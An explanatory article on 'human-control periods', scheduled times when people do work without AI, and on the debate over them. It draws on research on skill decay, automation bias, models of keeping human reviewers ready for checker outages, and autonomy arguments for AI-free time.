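# Requiring Periods of Human Control over AI Systems

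## What a human-control period is

A human-control period, or control period, is a stretch of time, fixed in advance, in which a person does the work or makes the decisions instead of an AI system. For example, a software team might let coding assistants write much of its code from Monday to Thursday, then switch them off every Friday so that the programmers write it themselves. The rationale is that people who hand most of a job to a machine should still do it often enough to remain capable of it and to keep some say in how it is done.

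The website No AI Fridays promotes working without AI on Fridays, and some programmers choose their own day. In *No AI Mondays*, the software engineer Adamakis (2025) explained that he started his Mondays because he feared his skills would atrophy. He still calls AI a great tool. It saves him a lot of time on unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. He has written enough of them to recognise a misleading one, so he can use AI quickly "because I know where I'm going". His Mondays are meant to protect that kind of knowledge.

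A control period is fixed in advance, so a programmer who turns off the assistant because it annoys her is not keeping one. It must also take work away from the AI. The Russian commentator Лубнина (2026), in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* (Lubnina, "They Fear for the Development of Young Employees"), reported that the file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles for its staff, which would not do this. She also described the entrepreneur Ryan Deiss's "10-80-10" rule, under which a person thinks first, the AI does most of the work and a person judges the result. This is not a control period because it divides each task, rather than the week, between person and machine.

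### One loan desk, four arrangements

The control period is easy to confuse with the older ideas of human in the loop, human on the loop, and override. For example, a bank might buy an AI system to screen loan applications. The company that supplies the system is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. The system reads each file and works out whether the bank should lend.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. A loan applicant, for example, hears nothing until a loan officer accepts or rejects the system's recommendation. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Applicants get their answers within seconds, and the officer follows the decisions on a screen and opens a file if something looks odd.

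Override is a person's power to step in at any moment and stop, reverse or replace what an AI system is doing. The loan officer uses it when she approves a loan the system refused, or shuts the system down after a series of strange refusals. Because override is a power rather than a working pattern, a bank can combine it with any of the other arrangements.

During a control period, which might be every Wednesday morning, the system is off and the loan officers read the files and decide for themselves. They do this whether or not anything has gone wrong. An officer who usually agrees with the system might go a year without overriding it, but she would still decide loans on her own every week.

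| Arrangement | What happens to an application | If the officer does nothing | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The AI recommends; the officer approves or refuses | The application waits | On every file |
| Human on the loop | The AI decides; the officer watches | The AI's decision stands | When the officer steps in |
| Override | The officer stops, reverses or replaces the AI's decision | The AI carries on | Whenever the officer chooses |
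| Control period | The officer reads the file and decides, with the AI off | The application waits | On every file, during the fixed hours |

Other writers use these terms more loosely. *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), a short critique from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, says that "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, and that policymakers then adopted "on the loop" in a way that moved people further from the machinery. Its model of a human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a malfunction. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, but automated systems now decide in milliseconds, and the critique concludes that a person who is merely on the loop will almost certainly be unable to question and stop them as he did.

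University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) lists three things a person needs to override a system: time, skill, and knowledge that should come from somewhere other than the system itself. A judge who receives a recommended sentence from a computer, for example, can also consult case law. Someone who knows only what the system displays may end up clicking "OK" automatically. The paper ties skill to how often a person practises the action, so a bank that already has an override has one reason to want a control period as well.

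Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that a person's decision must take effect. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let her change it and must keep her change. They would assign authority by risk. The AI would handle routine tasks alone, make proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and serve only as a support tool where the risk is high. A control period assigns authority by time. If one starts on Wednesday, a person decides on the kind of small loan that the AI granted by itself on Tuesday, even though the risk is the same.

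### What separates one proposal from another

Proposals differ in whose control they protect. No Sloptober (2026) is a challenge for individual users to spend October without any tool built on a language model, at home and at work. The software company Atlassian offers a template for teams of workers. Other proposals concern operators, the people who run a power station or fly an aircraft.

The benefit to the public is less clear. As the Carnegie Council critique notes, the people with access to such systems are a narrow group and do not necessarily represent those whom the systems affect. If loan officers work without AI on a Wednesday morning, they get practice, but applicants benefit only if they would rather have a human decision and their files come up that morning.

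A scheme must also specify which functions people take over from the AI. The strictest version of No Sloptober excludes chatbots, coding agents, AI code review and the AI summaries above search results, while No AI Fridays leaves code-review tools on. At the bank, officers might decide every loan themselves while software still verified the applicants' identities. If the rule were only "no AI", they wouldn't know whether the fraud filter could stay on.

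Human-control periods last from a few hours to a month. In Atlassian's template, a team uses AI for as much of its normal work as it can on one day, then works without it on the next, which is called the "AI Pause Day". Members may slip and use AI that day if they record it, and the team discusses the experience for 15 to 20 minutes at its next meeting. "No AI December", which a teacher described in Edutopia (2025), lasted all month. He got the idea when he saw a train passenger trying to retrieve an earphone from between the seats and noticed that his own first instinct was to ask ChatGPT how to do it.

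The last choice is the purpose, which may be skill, alertness, autonomy or safety. Atlassian's template has another purpose, finding out where AI helps. The purpose affects many of the other choices, especially timing. Windows Central reported a joke by Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that companies should ban Microsoft's Copilot assistant on Friday afternoons, because by then many users may be too lazy to check its output. Such a ban would be a control period for safety, which belongs in the hours when people check AI output least carefully. A bank that wanted to keep its officers skilled would instead choose hours when they were fresh enough to learn. For alertness, short and frequent periods make more sense than a whole day once a week. If the purpose is autonomy, there is a case for letting each person pick the time.

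### Skill decay, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants under automatic control, already contained much of the reasoning behind control periods. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers do not know how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge objected that only someone who is already running the process by hand can do this well.

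Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Bainbridge's example is an operator moving a process from one level of output to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may be a novice again. Operators also tend to be called on to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

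Mental skills have the same weakness, in her view, because people readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The concern here is unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task when the AI is off. A loan officer's results with the system on are a poor measure of unaided performance.

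Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss problems it fails to flag. A loan officer shows it when she refuses a sound applicant on the system's recommendation, or passes a forged payslip because the system raised no warning. Bainbridge described the conditions for this bias without using the term. Operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A plant may also install a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise later research in which experts showed the bias too and neither training nor instructions prevented it.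 This is a reason to expect less from a control period here, because an officer who judges well on a day without the system may still defer to it the next day.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the slower and poorer response of people who must take over a task they were only watching. It can affect people whose skills are intact. Bainbridge explained that the operator of a manual plant has a mental picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Building that picture takes time, so operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Someone who has to act at once on an alarm must work from minimal information. Watching more closely does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display, a finding Bainbridge took from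 laboratory studies of vigilance. A control period gives people the picture while it lasts and perhaps for a little while afterwards, so an officer who read every file on Wednesday morning still knows little about what the system did on Friday.

To counter the loss of manual skill, Bainbridge suggested what amounts to a control period, in which the operator might "use hands-on control for a short period in each shift". She gave no length for the period and no evidence that it worked. She expected some readers to find the suggestion laughable, and said that they must then provide practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about, and neither kind of practice helps with failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that those failures need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot supply one and the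 consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The paper also describes an automated plant Bainbridge knew of where the night crew, unless managers stayed on site, would turn off the automatic control without permission and run the process by hand. She connected this with the workers' skill, which assures them that they can take over if they must and makes up a large part of their status, at work and outside it. Workers may therefore want control periods for reasons that their employer does not share.

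### How far the idea has got

Control periods for AI remain a matter of personal habit and advice. No enacted law appears to set a daily quota of human control over AI. Bills and party programmes that propose one are harder to rule out, partly because the idea has no settled name. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. Aviation and nuclear power do have practice floors, which are rules that set a minimum amount of recent practice for keeping a licence or duty.

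Лубнина reported that partners at Boston Consulting Group advise companies to introduce "days without AI", which they compare to school tests without a calculator. In an internal survey, nearly 90% of managers blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI's answers, and more than half worried about the development of junior staff. The survey measured managers' opinions rather than anyone's skill, and Лубнина cautioned that there is still no convincing scientific evidence that constant use of AI degrades the brain.

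Regular practice by a whole company is harder to document. The No AI Fridays scheme lists only one participant, the web-programming library htmx, based on a statement from someone who signs as its CEO. But the creator of htmx once declared everyone its CEO as a running joke, so the listing isn't evidence that a company has adopted the scheme. The better-documented cases involve one engineer, who goes without AI on Mondays, and a teacher and his friend, who spent a December without it.

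People disagree about whether control periods should go further than this. Some want them so that people keep the skills to take over when the AI fails or is unavailable. Others value time without AI for the sake of personal autonomy, even if the AI never fails. Advocates of override hold that people need the power to step in at any moment, which fixed hours do not give them. Opponents of compulsory takeovers argue that they reduce output and lead to worse decisions wherever the AI decides better than the person.

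## The case for keeping human skill in reserve

The argument from skill builds on Bainbridge's point that people can take over from a failed machine only if they can still do its work. The newer part of the argument holds that an employer acting sensibly in its own interest will let its staff's skills decline, and more so as the AI improves. If that is right, ordinary good management won't preserve those skills, and a required period of human control is one measure that might.

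Gan and Gan turned this argument into a mathematical model. In their example, a team maintains important software, and both an automated service and staff check each change for errors. The service works well, so staff reviews get faster and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Then the service becomes unavailable, or the software changes in a way the service does not cover. Under company policy, experienced staff will review the changes instead. Gan and Gan ask how the company knows that those staff can still recognise the errors, and that their ability will last until help arrives.

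### How a better checker weakens the reserve

In the model, people catch errors by combining three kinds of evidence: basic evidence that anyone could use, such as an elementary test; the output of the automated checker; and the skill of trained staff. Each has a score, and the scores add up. Basic evidence is worth 0.25. The checker is worth 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and nothing when it is down. Staff skill is worth whatever the organisation has maintained. If E is the total, the chance of catching an error is

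Φ(√E − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability. The 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, at which reviewers wrongly reject one sound change in 20. Gan and Gan hold this rate fixed because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

The formula has diminishing returns. For example, if staff have a skill score of 0.48, one more point of skill raises detection from about 53% to 64% with the weakest checker running, from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest, and from 21.5% to about 37% with no checker. So a better checker greatly reduces the value of extra skill while the checker works, but doesn't change its value during an outage.

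Skill also decays. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, 15% of it disappears each period, and the checker is down a fifth of the time, usually in long spells. The organisation can replace lost skill by reserving some routine work for people to practise on, which reduces speed and volume, or by paying for dedicated training. It weighs the lost output and the training expense against the harm from missed errors, now and in all later periods. It foresees the decay and bears the full harm of every error it misses, so the result does not depend on managers being careless or on others bearing the losses.

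Gan and Gan then compared three organisations that differ only in their checker. In each, the checker fails after a long time without an outage.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill score | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
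| Detection after 1 period of outage | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Detection after 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detection after 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker misses 0.7% of errors while the checker runs and 78.5% when the checker first fails. People with no training for the task would miss 87.4%, so the organisation's reviewers have become little better than untrained staff. The organisation starts rebuilding their skill immediately, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the organisation with the weakest checker.

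An organisation that cares about the total number of errors does better with a strong checker and rusty staff than with a weaker checker. Over a long simulated history that includes outages, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of all errors, against 15.0% with the weakest. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% against 23.0%. The case for keeping a reserve therefore applies to people who particularly want protection during an outage.

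Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. The direction of the result also depends on skill and the checker being substitutes, so that more of one reduces the value of the other. In the model, this always holds if the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Under a stricter limit, the two can reinforce each other where detection is below half, but a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the existing one catches at least half of the errors using only the basic evidence. Outside the model, some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and a better tool of that kind could make expertise more valuable.

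The scores can also be added together only if the people and the checker provide independent evidence. If both rely on the same faulty reference manual, they will miss the same errors. The model leaves out automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem. Its reviewers lose skill but always know what is going on and never defer to the machine, so real reviewers may do worse at the start of an outage than their skill alone would suggest.

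### Why retraining comes too late

Gan and Gan use simple arithmetic to argue that an organisation cannot rely on retraining its staff once it needs them. Suppose the team needs a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. A team that starts at 1 has 0.90 at the next decision, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it falls short at every decision after the first. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. The required surplus grows quickly with the delay. By the same formula, a team whose training took eight periods to help would need to start with about 2.09.

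The reserve can be smaller if trainees are close to finishing when the outage begins, if qualified outsiders can arrive sooner, or if working by hand during the outage restores skill. The team also needs to cover only as many periods as the outage lasts. This is still the strongest part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on how organisations make decisions or whether AI caused the loss of skill. It needs only a target, a rate of decay and a training time, all of which an organisation could try to measure. The recovery in the table above is more optimistic because it assumes that new training helps from the next period.

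Whether outages tend to persist affects an organisation's incentive to prepare for them. Gan and Gan calculated the benefit of a first unit of skill to an organisation with the middle checker, with total downtime held at 20%. If an outage today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow, the benefit is 2.46 in the model's units of cost. If outages and working spells tend to persist, the benefit is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation therefore has the least incentive to build skill while the checker works, which is when it has time to do so.

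### What a minimum standard would cost

An organisation could commit to a detection floor, a minimum chance of catching an error whenever the checker fails, instead of minimising its expected losses. Gan and Gan calculated the effect of a 50% floor for organisations that all start with the same skill. Without the floor, the combined loss from maintenance and missed errors is 1.835 per period with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the strongest. The floor adds nothing in the first two cases, because those organisations would hold enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker it adds 0.106, or about 15%.

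That brings the total to 0.807, which is still a third below the total for the middle checker. On these numbers, an organisation can have both the best checker and a decent reserve. But it has no reason of its own to keep the reserve, so someone might want to require it. A minimum level of skill is also easier to set than an ideal one, because nobody has to estimate how often rare outages will happen or how long they'll last.

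The incentive is weaker still for an organisation that bears only part of the harm. A bank may lose little when it wrongly refuses a loan, while the applicant loses a house. In the illustration, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill score of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its detection at the start of an outage is 23% instead of 50%. Liability could correct this, but it would not produce a floor by itself, because the organisation with the strongest checker bears all of the harm and still detects only 21.5%.

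Skilled staff are only one way to meet such a standard. If the reviewers accept a false-alarm rate of 20% during an outage, which means holding up one sound change in five, the organisation with the strongest checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start and meets the floor with no extra skill. A second automated checker might also be enough, or the organisation might suspend the service until the first one is back. Loan applications, for example, can often wait a day. Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve may be zero in such cases, and say their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work. The case for a reserve is strongest where decisions can't wait and no other check is available.

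### Paying for skill before the AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats the problem as a firm's investment decision. In the model, the AI outperforms the worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails, and then the worker does the job alone. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker, which the paper calls engagement. More engagement could mean closer review of the AI's output or more hands-on work. Engagement reduces current output, because the worker is less productive than the AI, but it builds skill that the firm can use if the AI fails in the next period. Skill built in the second period has no later use, so a firm whose workers can't leave stops engaging them altogether in that period.

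As the AI becomes more reliable, a worker must be engaged in more of the work to keep their skill level steady, because the AI's failures are what give the worker practice. The share of work that must go through the worker is g/(fp + g), where g is the rate at which skill erodes, f is the rate of learning and p is the probability that the AI fails. With the erosion rate of 0.3 and learning rate of 0.5 that Singh and colleagues use in several examples, this share is 55% if the AI fails half of the time and 92% if it fails one time in 20. A control period could be seen as a planned failure that replaces the missing practice. The model does not include control periods, but Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings among the tools that institutions use, along with Shell's rule that early-career employees must frame a problem before they use AI on it.

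In both models, skill declines as AI improves, but the models differ in which improvements matter. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). If workers cannot leave, a firm that expects AI to become more reliable engages them less, but an expected rise in capability makes no difference, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is off. In Gan and Gan's model, people also contribute while the checker is on, so a more accurate checker can reduce investment in skill even if it fails as often as before.

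Which model fits depends on the job. Gan and Gan's model fits a reviewer who reads every change alongside an automated checker. Singh and colleagues' model is closer to the work of a specialist who gives remote guidance when a driverless car meets an ambiguous road. A rule might therefore need to give the reserve more protection after every upgrade in the first kind of job, but only after upgrades that make failures rarer in the second.

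Gan and Gan count departing staff as part of the decay of skill. Singh and colleagues examine what happens when workers can take their skill to another employer. If workers give little weight to the skills a job will teach them, a firm invests no more in skill than it would if they could not leave, and usually less, since a rival may get the benefit. In one of their numerical examples, one of two identical firms engages its workers fully and the other not at all, and both later draw on the same pool of workers. The firm that built no skill earns 7.732 per worker, and the other earns 7.465. A rule that applied to both firms would remove this advantage, which is a reason to regulate a whole industry instead of relying on each employer.

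Competition for staff can also encourage firms to maintain human skill. If firms all pay similar wages and workers care about their future prospects, jobs that build skill attract people, so some employers might voluntarily offer time without AI. But Singh and colleagues find that this motive favours workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because their practice reduces output the least and raises their future wages the most. The labour market alone may therefore give practice to the workers who need it least, whereas a firm that only wants a fallback would start with its least skilled workers.

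### Why an organisation may not notice or turn back

Foresight does not solve the problem in either model, and *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different one. In that model, a manager decides how heavily a worker should use AI. The worker ends up less productive than before the AI arrived, and the manager fully expects this but can still choose it because the early productivity gains outweigh the later loss. A manager who cares mainly about the next few quarters accepts a bigger loss, and the worker, who has a longer career to consider, can end up worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI.

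Managers may not see the loss of skill coming. *The Capability Transfer*, a 2026 paper on how firms lose expertise, points out that output rises in the short run whether or not an AI deployment is eroding skill, and that wage savings do not reveal the difference either. The paper therefore supports testing people periodically without AI. The case for testing a whole cohort is stronger than the case for testing one worker, because no individual's output shows that the cohort has stopped learning.

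Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, described what happened when an accounting firm stopped using software that automated much of its fixed-asset accounting. The firm learned from a client that the reports its accountants then made by hand contained errors, and it had to hire the software's supplier to correct them. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but it had worked almost flawlessly, so the accountants had stopped checking its reports and keeping up with tax law.

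The accountants could at least relearn what they had once known. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* raises the concern that today's experts direct AI well because they developed their judgement without it, and that fewer people now develop it that way. This reserve shrinks as the experts retire, even if none of them loses their skills. Maintaining it would require practice for beginners as well as experienced staff.

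Returning to manual work may also become harder with time. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of workers who copy their more successful peers and lose skill as they rely on AI. A temporary boost to AI's benefits, such as a period of low prices, can leave the population dependent on AI after the boost ends, because people who have lost their skills no longer do well without it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) uses a similar model, in which practice during AI-assisted work weakens the link between adoption and skill loss. With enough practice, a temporary boost no longer leads to lasting dependence. These results are theoretical, but they give a reason to protect practice early, before returning to manual work becomes difficult.

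### Whether the practice has to be live work

All these arguments support maintaining people's skill, but they do not show that people must do live work at fixed hours to maintain it. Gan and Gan say that simulations, independent diagnosis or designed exercises may replace routine work if they maintain the measured skill. In their illustration, the first units of training cost less than practice on live work, and the organisation with the strongest checker keeps some training but no routine practice.

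Judging by their numbers, a weekly control period would probably be too short by itself. Staff who did a fifth of the routine work by hand and had no training would settle at a skill score of about 0.67 and catch about 25% of errors at the start of an outage. To catch 50% through practice alone, they would have to do about three-quarters of the routine work by hand. The cheapest way to reach 50% in the illustration combines training with practice on 31% of the work. That mix depends on the assumed costs, which Gan and Gan did not measure.

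Caosun and Aral make an even less favourable assumption about short periods. In their model, a person's skill settles in proportion to the share of work they do without AI, so an analyst who uses AI half of the time keeps half of her potential skill. Someone who left everything to AI from Monday to Thursday and worked without it on Friday would keep a fifth. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short spell of manual control in each shift makes sense only if a little practice preserves much more than its proportional share of skill. Only evidence from real workers can show whether it does, because the effect of practice in the models is an assumption.

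The evidence on simulators is mixed and comes mostly from medical training. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. In nursing, *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* found three studies that compared whole courses that used more simulation with ones that used less. Two found similar results, and the third found better results with more simulation.

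Simulators seem less adequate on their own in endoscopy, where a doctor must steer a camera through a patient's body. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology Training (2005–2025)* describes a meta-analysis in which trainees who had used virtual-reality simulators did better than trainees with no simulation, but showed no clear advantage over those who had learned on patients. *Feasibility, usability, and validity assessment of a novel plug-and-play virtual endoscopy simulator* reviews earlier work and reports that residents who trained only on one simulator performed worse than residents taught at the bedside. Most of this research concerns people learning a skill for the first time. A loan officer or pilot maintaining a skill may need less realistic practice.

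The main reply to the case for simulators is that designed cases may not cover the range of real ones. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the psychologist Steve Casner and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, because they had learned the drill without learning to recognise the emergency.

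Some things are also hard to simulate. In interviews for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, pilots said that simulators on the ground reproduce visual illusions better than the misleading bodily sensations of real flight. This would matter less for loan officers or programmers, whose work already happens on a screen. A bank could create an exercise that looks exactly like the job by copying last year's applications and hiding the outcomes.

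The 747 study supports better drills at least as much as it supports live work. Casner advised varying the emergencies and sometimes surprising pilots, which a simulator can do at any time. Ordinary work without AI may not provide that practice. A loan officer could read files every Wednesday for a year without meeting a new kind of fraud, and a pilot could fly by hand for an entire career without losing an engine. But live files include whatever applicants and fraudsters have started doing since someone designed the drill. This matters because, as Gan and Gan note, a checker may fail when the work has drifted beyond what it covers, and people then face unfamiliar cases.

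An organisation can test whether its mix of exercises and live work is adequate by giving people cases with known answers. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound work. A test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases could distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%, but it would be too coarse to detect the skill lost in a single period without practice. Performance on designed cases can reflect performance on real ones. A study of 447 British mammogram readers, published among the conference abstracts of the *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), found that readers with high sensitivity in real screening scored better on an annual set of test cases than those with low sensitivity and specificity.

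Gan and Gan would base the minimum amount of unaided checking on the detection target rather than on hours, and would add a periodic test and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. Aviation and nuclear power instead set minimum practice in landings or shifts. Where a job has good test cases, the skill argument supports setting a performance standard and letting each organisation choose how its staff meet it. The case for fixed hours of live work is stronger where nobody can build a realistic test, or where the work changes faster than the exercises.

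## The case for time free of AI as personal autonomy

The argument from autonomy is that people have a claim to some time in which no AI steers what they do or think, even if their skills are intact. It applies even where the AI never fails or a second machine could replace it, cases in which the argument from skill gives no reason for a control period. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which compares what users in different cultures want from AI, describes autonomy as the capacity to live and make choices for oneself without influence or manipulation. A loan officer who always sees the system's recommendation before she opens a file may be as good a judge as ever, but she never finds out what she would have decided by herself.

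*Digital Domination* (2025) bases a related argument on republican liberty, a tradition in political philosophy in which a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with her at will, even if nobody does. The usual example is a servant with a kind master. Algorithms can shape behaviour and ideas at any time, so on this view they threaten freedom whether or not their developers abuse that power. The paper accepts that television and newspapers, which had the same power long before AI, also threaten liberty, but adds that algorithms are now so widespread that people can avoid them only by making extreme sacrifices. Someone who wanted to avoid advertisements based on the data Google collects, for example, would have to leave the internet almost entirely, even for work.

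If republican liberty is the reason for AI-free time, people should hold that time as a right, not as a favour from an employer. A servant whose master gives her Fridays off is still a servant, especially if he can take the day back. The argument also applies to systems that a control period at work would leave running, such as the one that chooses what a programmer sees on social media during her lunch break.

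### The AI-free sanctuaries manifesto

Antonio Pele, a law professor, proposed a right of this kind in 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. The Conversation published his essay, and the Irish news site The Journal reprinted it as *Is it time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces?* The essay includes a manifesto for "AI-free sanctuaries" with four articles, which he called provisional. He took the idea of sanctuary from Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of companies that profit from personal data, who had written about the churches and monasteries where oppressed people once found refuge. Pele wanted to ban some uses of AI, including AI-powered search engines and facial analysis in job interviews, but not AI in general.

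Pele's first article is a right to opt out of AI support in sensitive areas. Each person chooses the areas and the period. Someone who fixes the period in advance and does the work herself has a control period. The right also covers people affected by others' use of AI, so a patient could perhaps ask for a month of care without AI. But Pele allows opting out to mean either complete non-interference or "moderate interference". He does not define the latter, so a bank could argue that a credit score in the corner of a loan officer's screen is moderate.

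The second article, the most demanding of the four, requires that opting out never bring "any economic or social drawbacks". Suppose loan applicants who accept AI get an answer in seconds, while those who refuse it wait a week for a loan officer. The wait is a drawback, so the bank would have to hire more officers or delay everyone else's answers. If an employee opted out and produced less, her employer would presumably still have to pay her bonus. Pele does not say who should pay for this.

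The third article gives everyone the right to have a human make the final decision. It applies at all times, so it requires a human in the loop rather than a control period. An officer could comply by approving whatever the system recommends, so the article protects applicants only if the officer forms her own view.

The fourth article moves the choice from individuals to the state. Public authorities, together with civil society and companies, would identify sensitive areas, such as education and health, and groups, such as children, that should have little or no exposure to intrusive AI. Official protection can weaken quickly. In one of Pele's own examples, about a dozen US cities restricted or prohibited police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, but many began to back away from these limits in 2022 because people thought crime was rising.

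Pele defended the manifesto partly because he believed that people must be able to opt out to keep their ability to learn and make moral judgements. But nobody would have to prove they had lost such an ability before using the right, and in that respect it is a right to autonomy. There appears to be no later version that settles who pays or how much interference counts as moderate.

### A theory of gradual surrender

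Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, doubt Pele's assumption that people would know when they wanted to opt out. In their theory, people trade autonomy for help in amounts too small to notice. Each time someone uses an AI assistant, she gets an answer and practises the task a little less, and a system that adapts to its users also builds a better model of her.

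The theory has two timescales. Over minutes or hours, a steady flow of AI output can lead a person to stop weighing information and merely receive it. She can reverse this by stopping the flow and thinking for herself. Over weeks to years, her skills decay, and only sustained practice restores them. A Friday without AI might therefore make a programmer feel in charge again without restoring anything she has forgotten.

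Margondai and colleagues predict a "surrender threshold" in the slower process. A person who stops using AI before reaching it copes fairly well. Someone who has passed it is reluctant to stop, has less confidence in her own judgement and finds uncertainty hard to bear, and in advanced cases she cannot do the task at all without AI. Experts may approach the threshold more slowly in their own field than outside it. People can recover the ability, because they relearn things faster than they first learned them, but an emergency may not leave time for that.

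The final stage is "preference inversion", in which a person experiences her dependence as a preference. It occurs only when she prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task to the required standard unaided, and discounts or denies the loss. Someone who knows what she has given up, or who could still do the task, is delegating rationally. If preference inversion became common, few people would ask for AI-free time, and governments could infer little from the lack of demand about whether people needed it.

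A familiar objection is that similar worries go back to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues reply that writing and calculators each replaced one limited function, while AI can replace judgement. They add that nobody designed calculators to keep people using them for as long as possible, and that calculators didn't learn their users' habits. These last two points apply better to consumer chatbots than to a bank's loan system, since the bank has no reason to prolong a loan officer's working day and the system may store nothing about her.

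Margondai and colleagues propose a "recovery mechanism". When the user asks for it, the AI stops supplying information, gives her a quiet period to think and returns the decision to her. They argue that she should take full responsibility for the outcome only if she has recovered the ability to decide well, since otherwise she would take the blame for a system she could not realistically control. They also recommend scheduled unaided practice in hospitals, and rotations in defence and aerospace during which operators work without algorithmic support. They advise individuals to deliberately spend periods without AI in activities they consider part of their identity. A novelist, for example, might write without AI but let it do her tax return. They do not say how long or how frequent any of these periods should be.

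This theory is still untested. Margondai and colleagues propose following matched groups of people with and without AI over a long period and regularly testing everyone unaided. As people delegate more, their performance should fall roughly in a straight line if skill simply decays with disuse, or hold up for a while and then drop sharply if there is a threshold. Researchers would have to examine each person separately, because averaging people who drop at different times can produce a smooth decline. The unaided tests could also distort the result, since each one gives people some practice. Even a sharp drop would not confirm preference inversion, which is a claim about what people want and what they admit to themselves. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that any intervention prevents the long-term loss of ability, so their call for scheduled practice is untested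 too.

### Four days without language models

There is a little evidence on how people experience AI-free time. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 10 frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, who gave up language models for four working days. They kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. They reported that they understood their work more clearly because they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and that the results felt like their own. Some realised that they had been handing over tasks at the core of their profession to language models.

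These benefits appeared within days and did not depend on any gain in skill, which is what we would expect if the autonomy argument is right. But the study was small, had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. Participants also found the four days frustrating. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so much longer. Another put tasks off until the study ended, which suggests a problem for control periods in general. A loan officer, for example, could leave every difficult file until the system comes back on instead of deciding those cases without it.

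Two participants show how hard it would be to diagnose preference inversion. A graduate student in computer science decided that learning to code unaided wasn't worth her time, since she is a researcher and not a developer. She had considered what she was giving up, so she seems to be delegating rationally. An undergraduate said that she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, didn't think she could, and had little will to learn because "ChatGPT helps me so well anyway". She may be discounting a serious loss or correctly judging it to be small, although strictly speaking she hasn't lost the ability, because she never had it.

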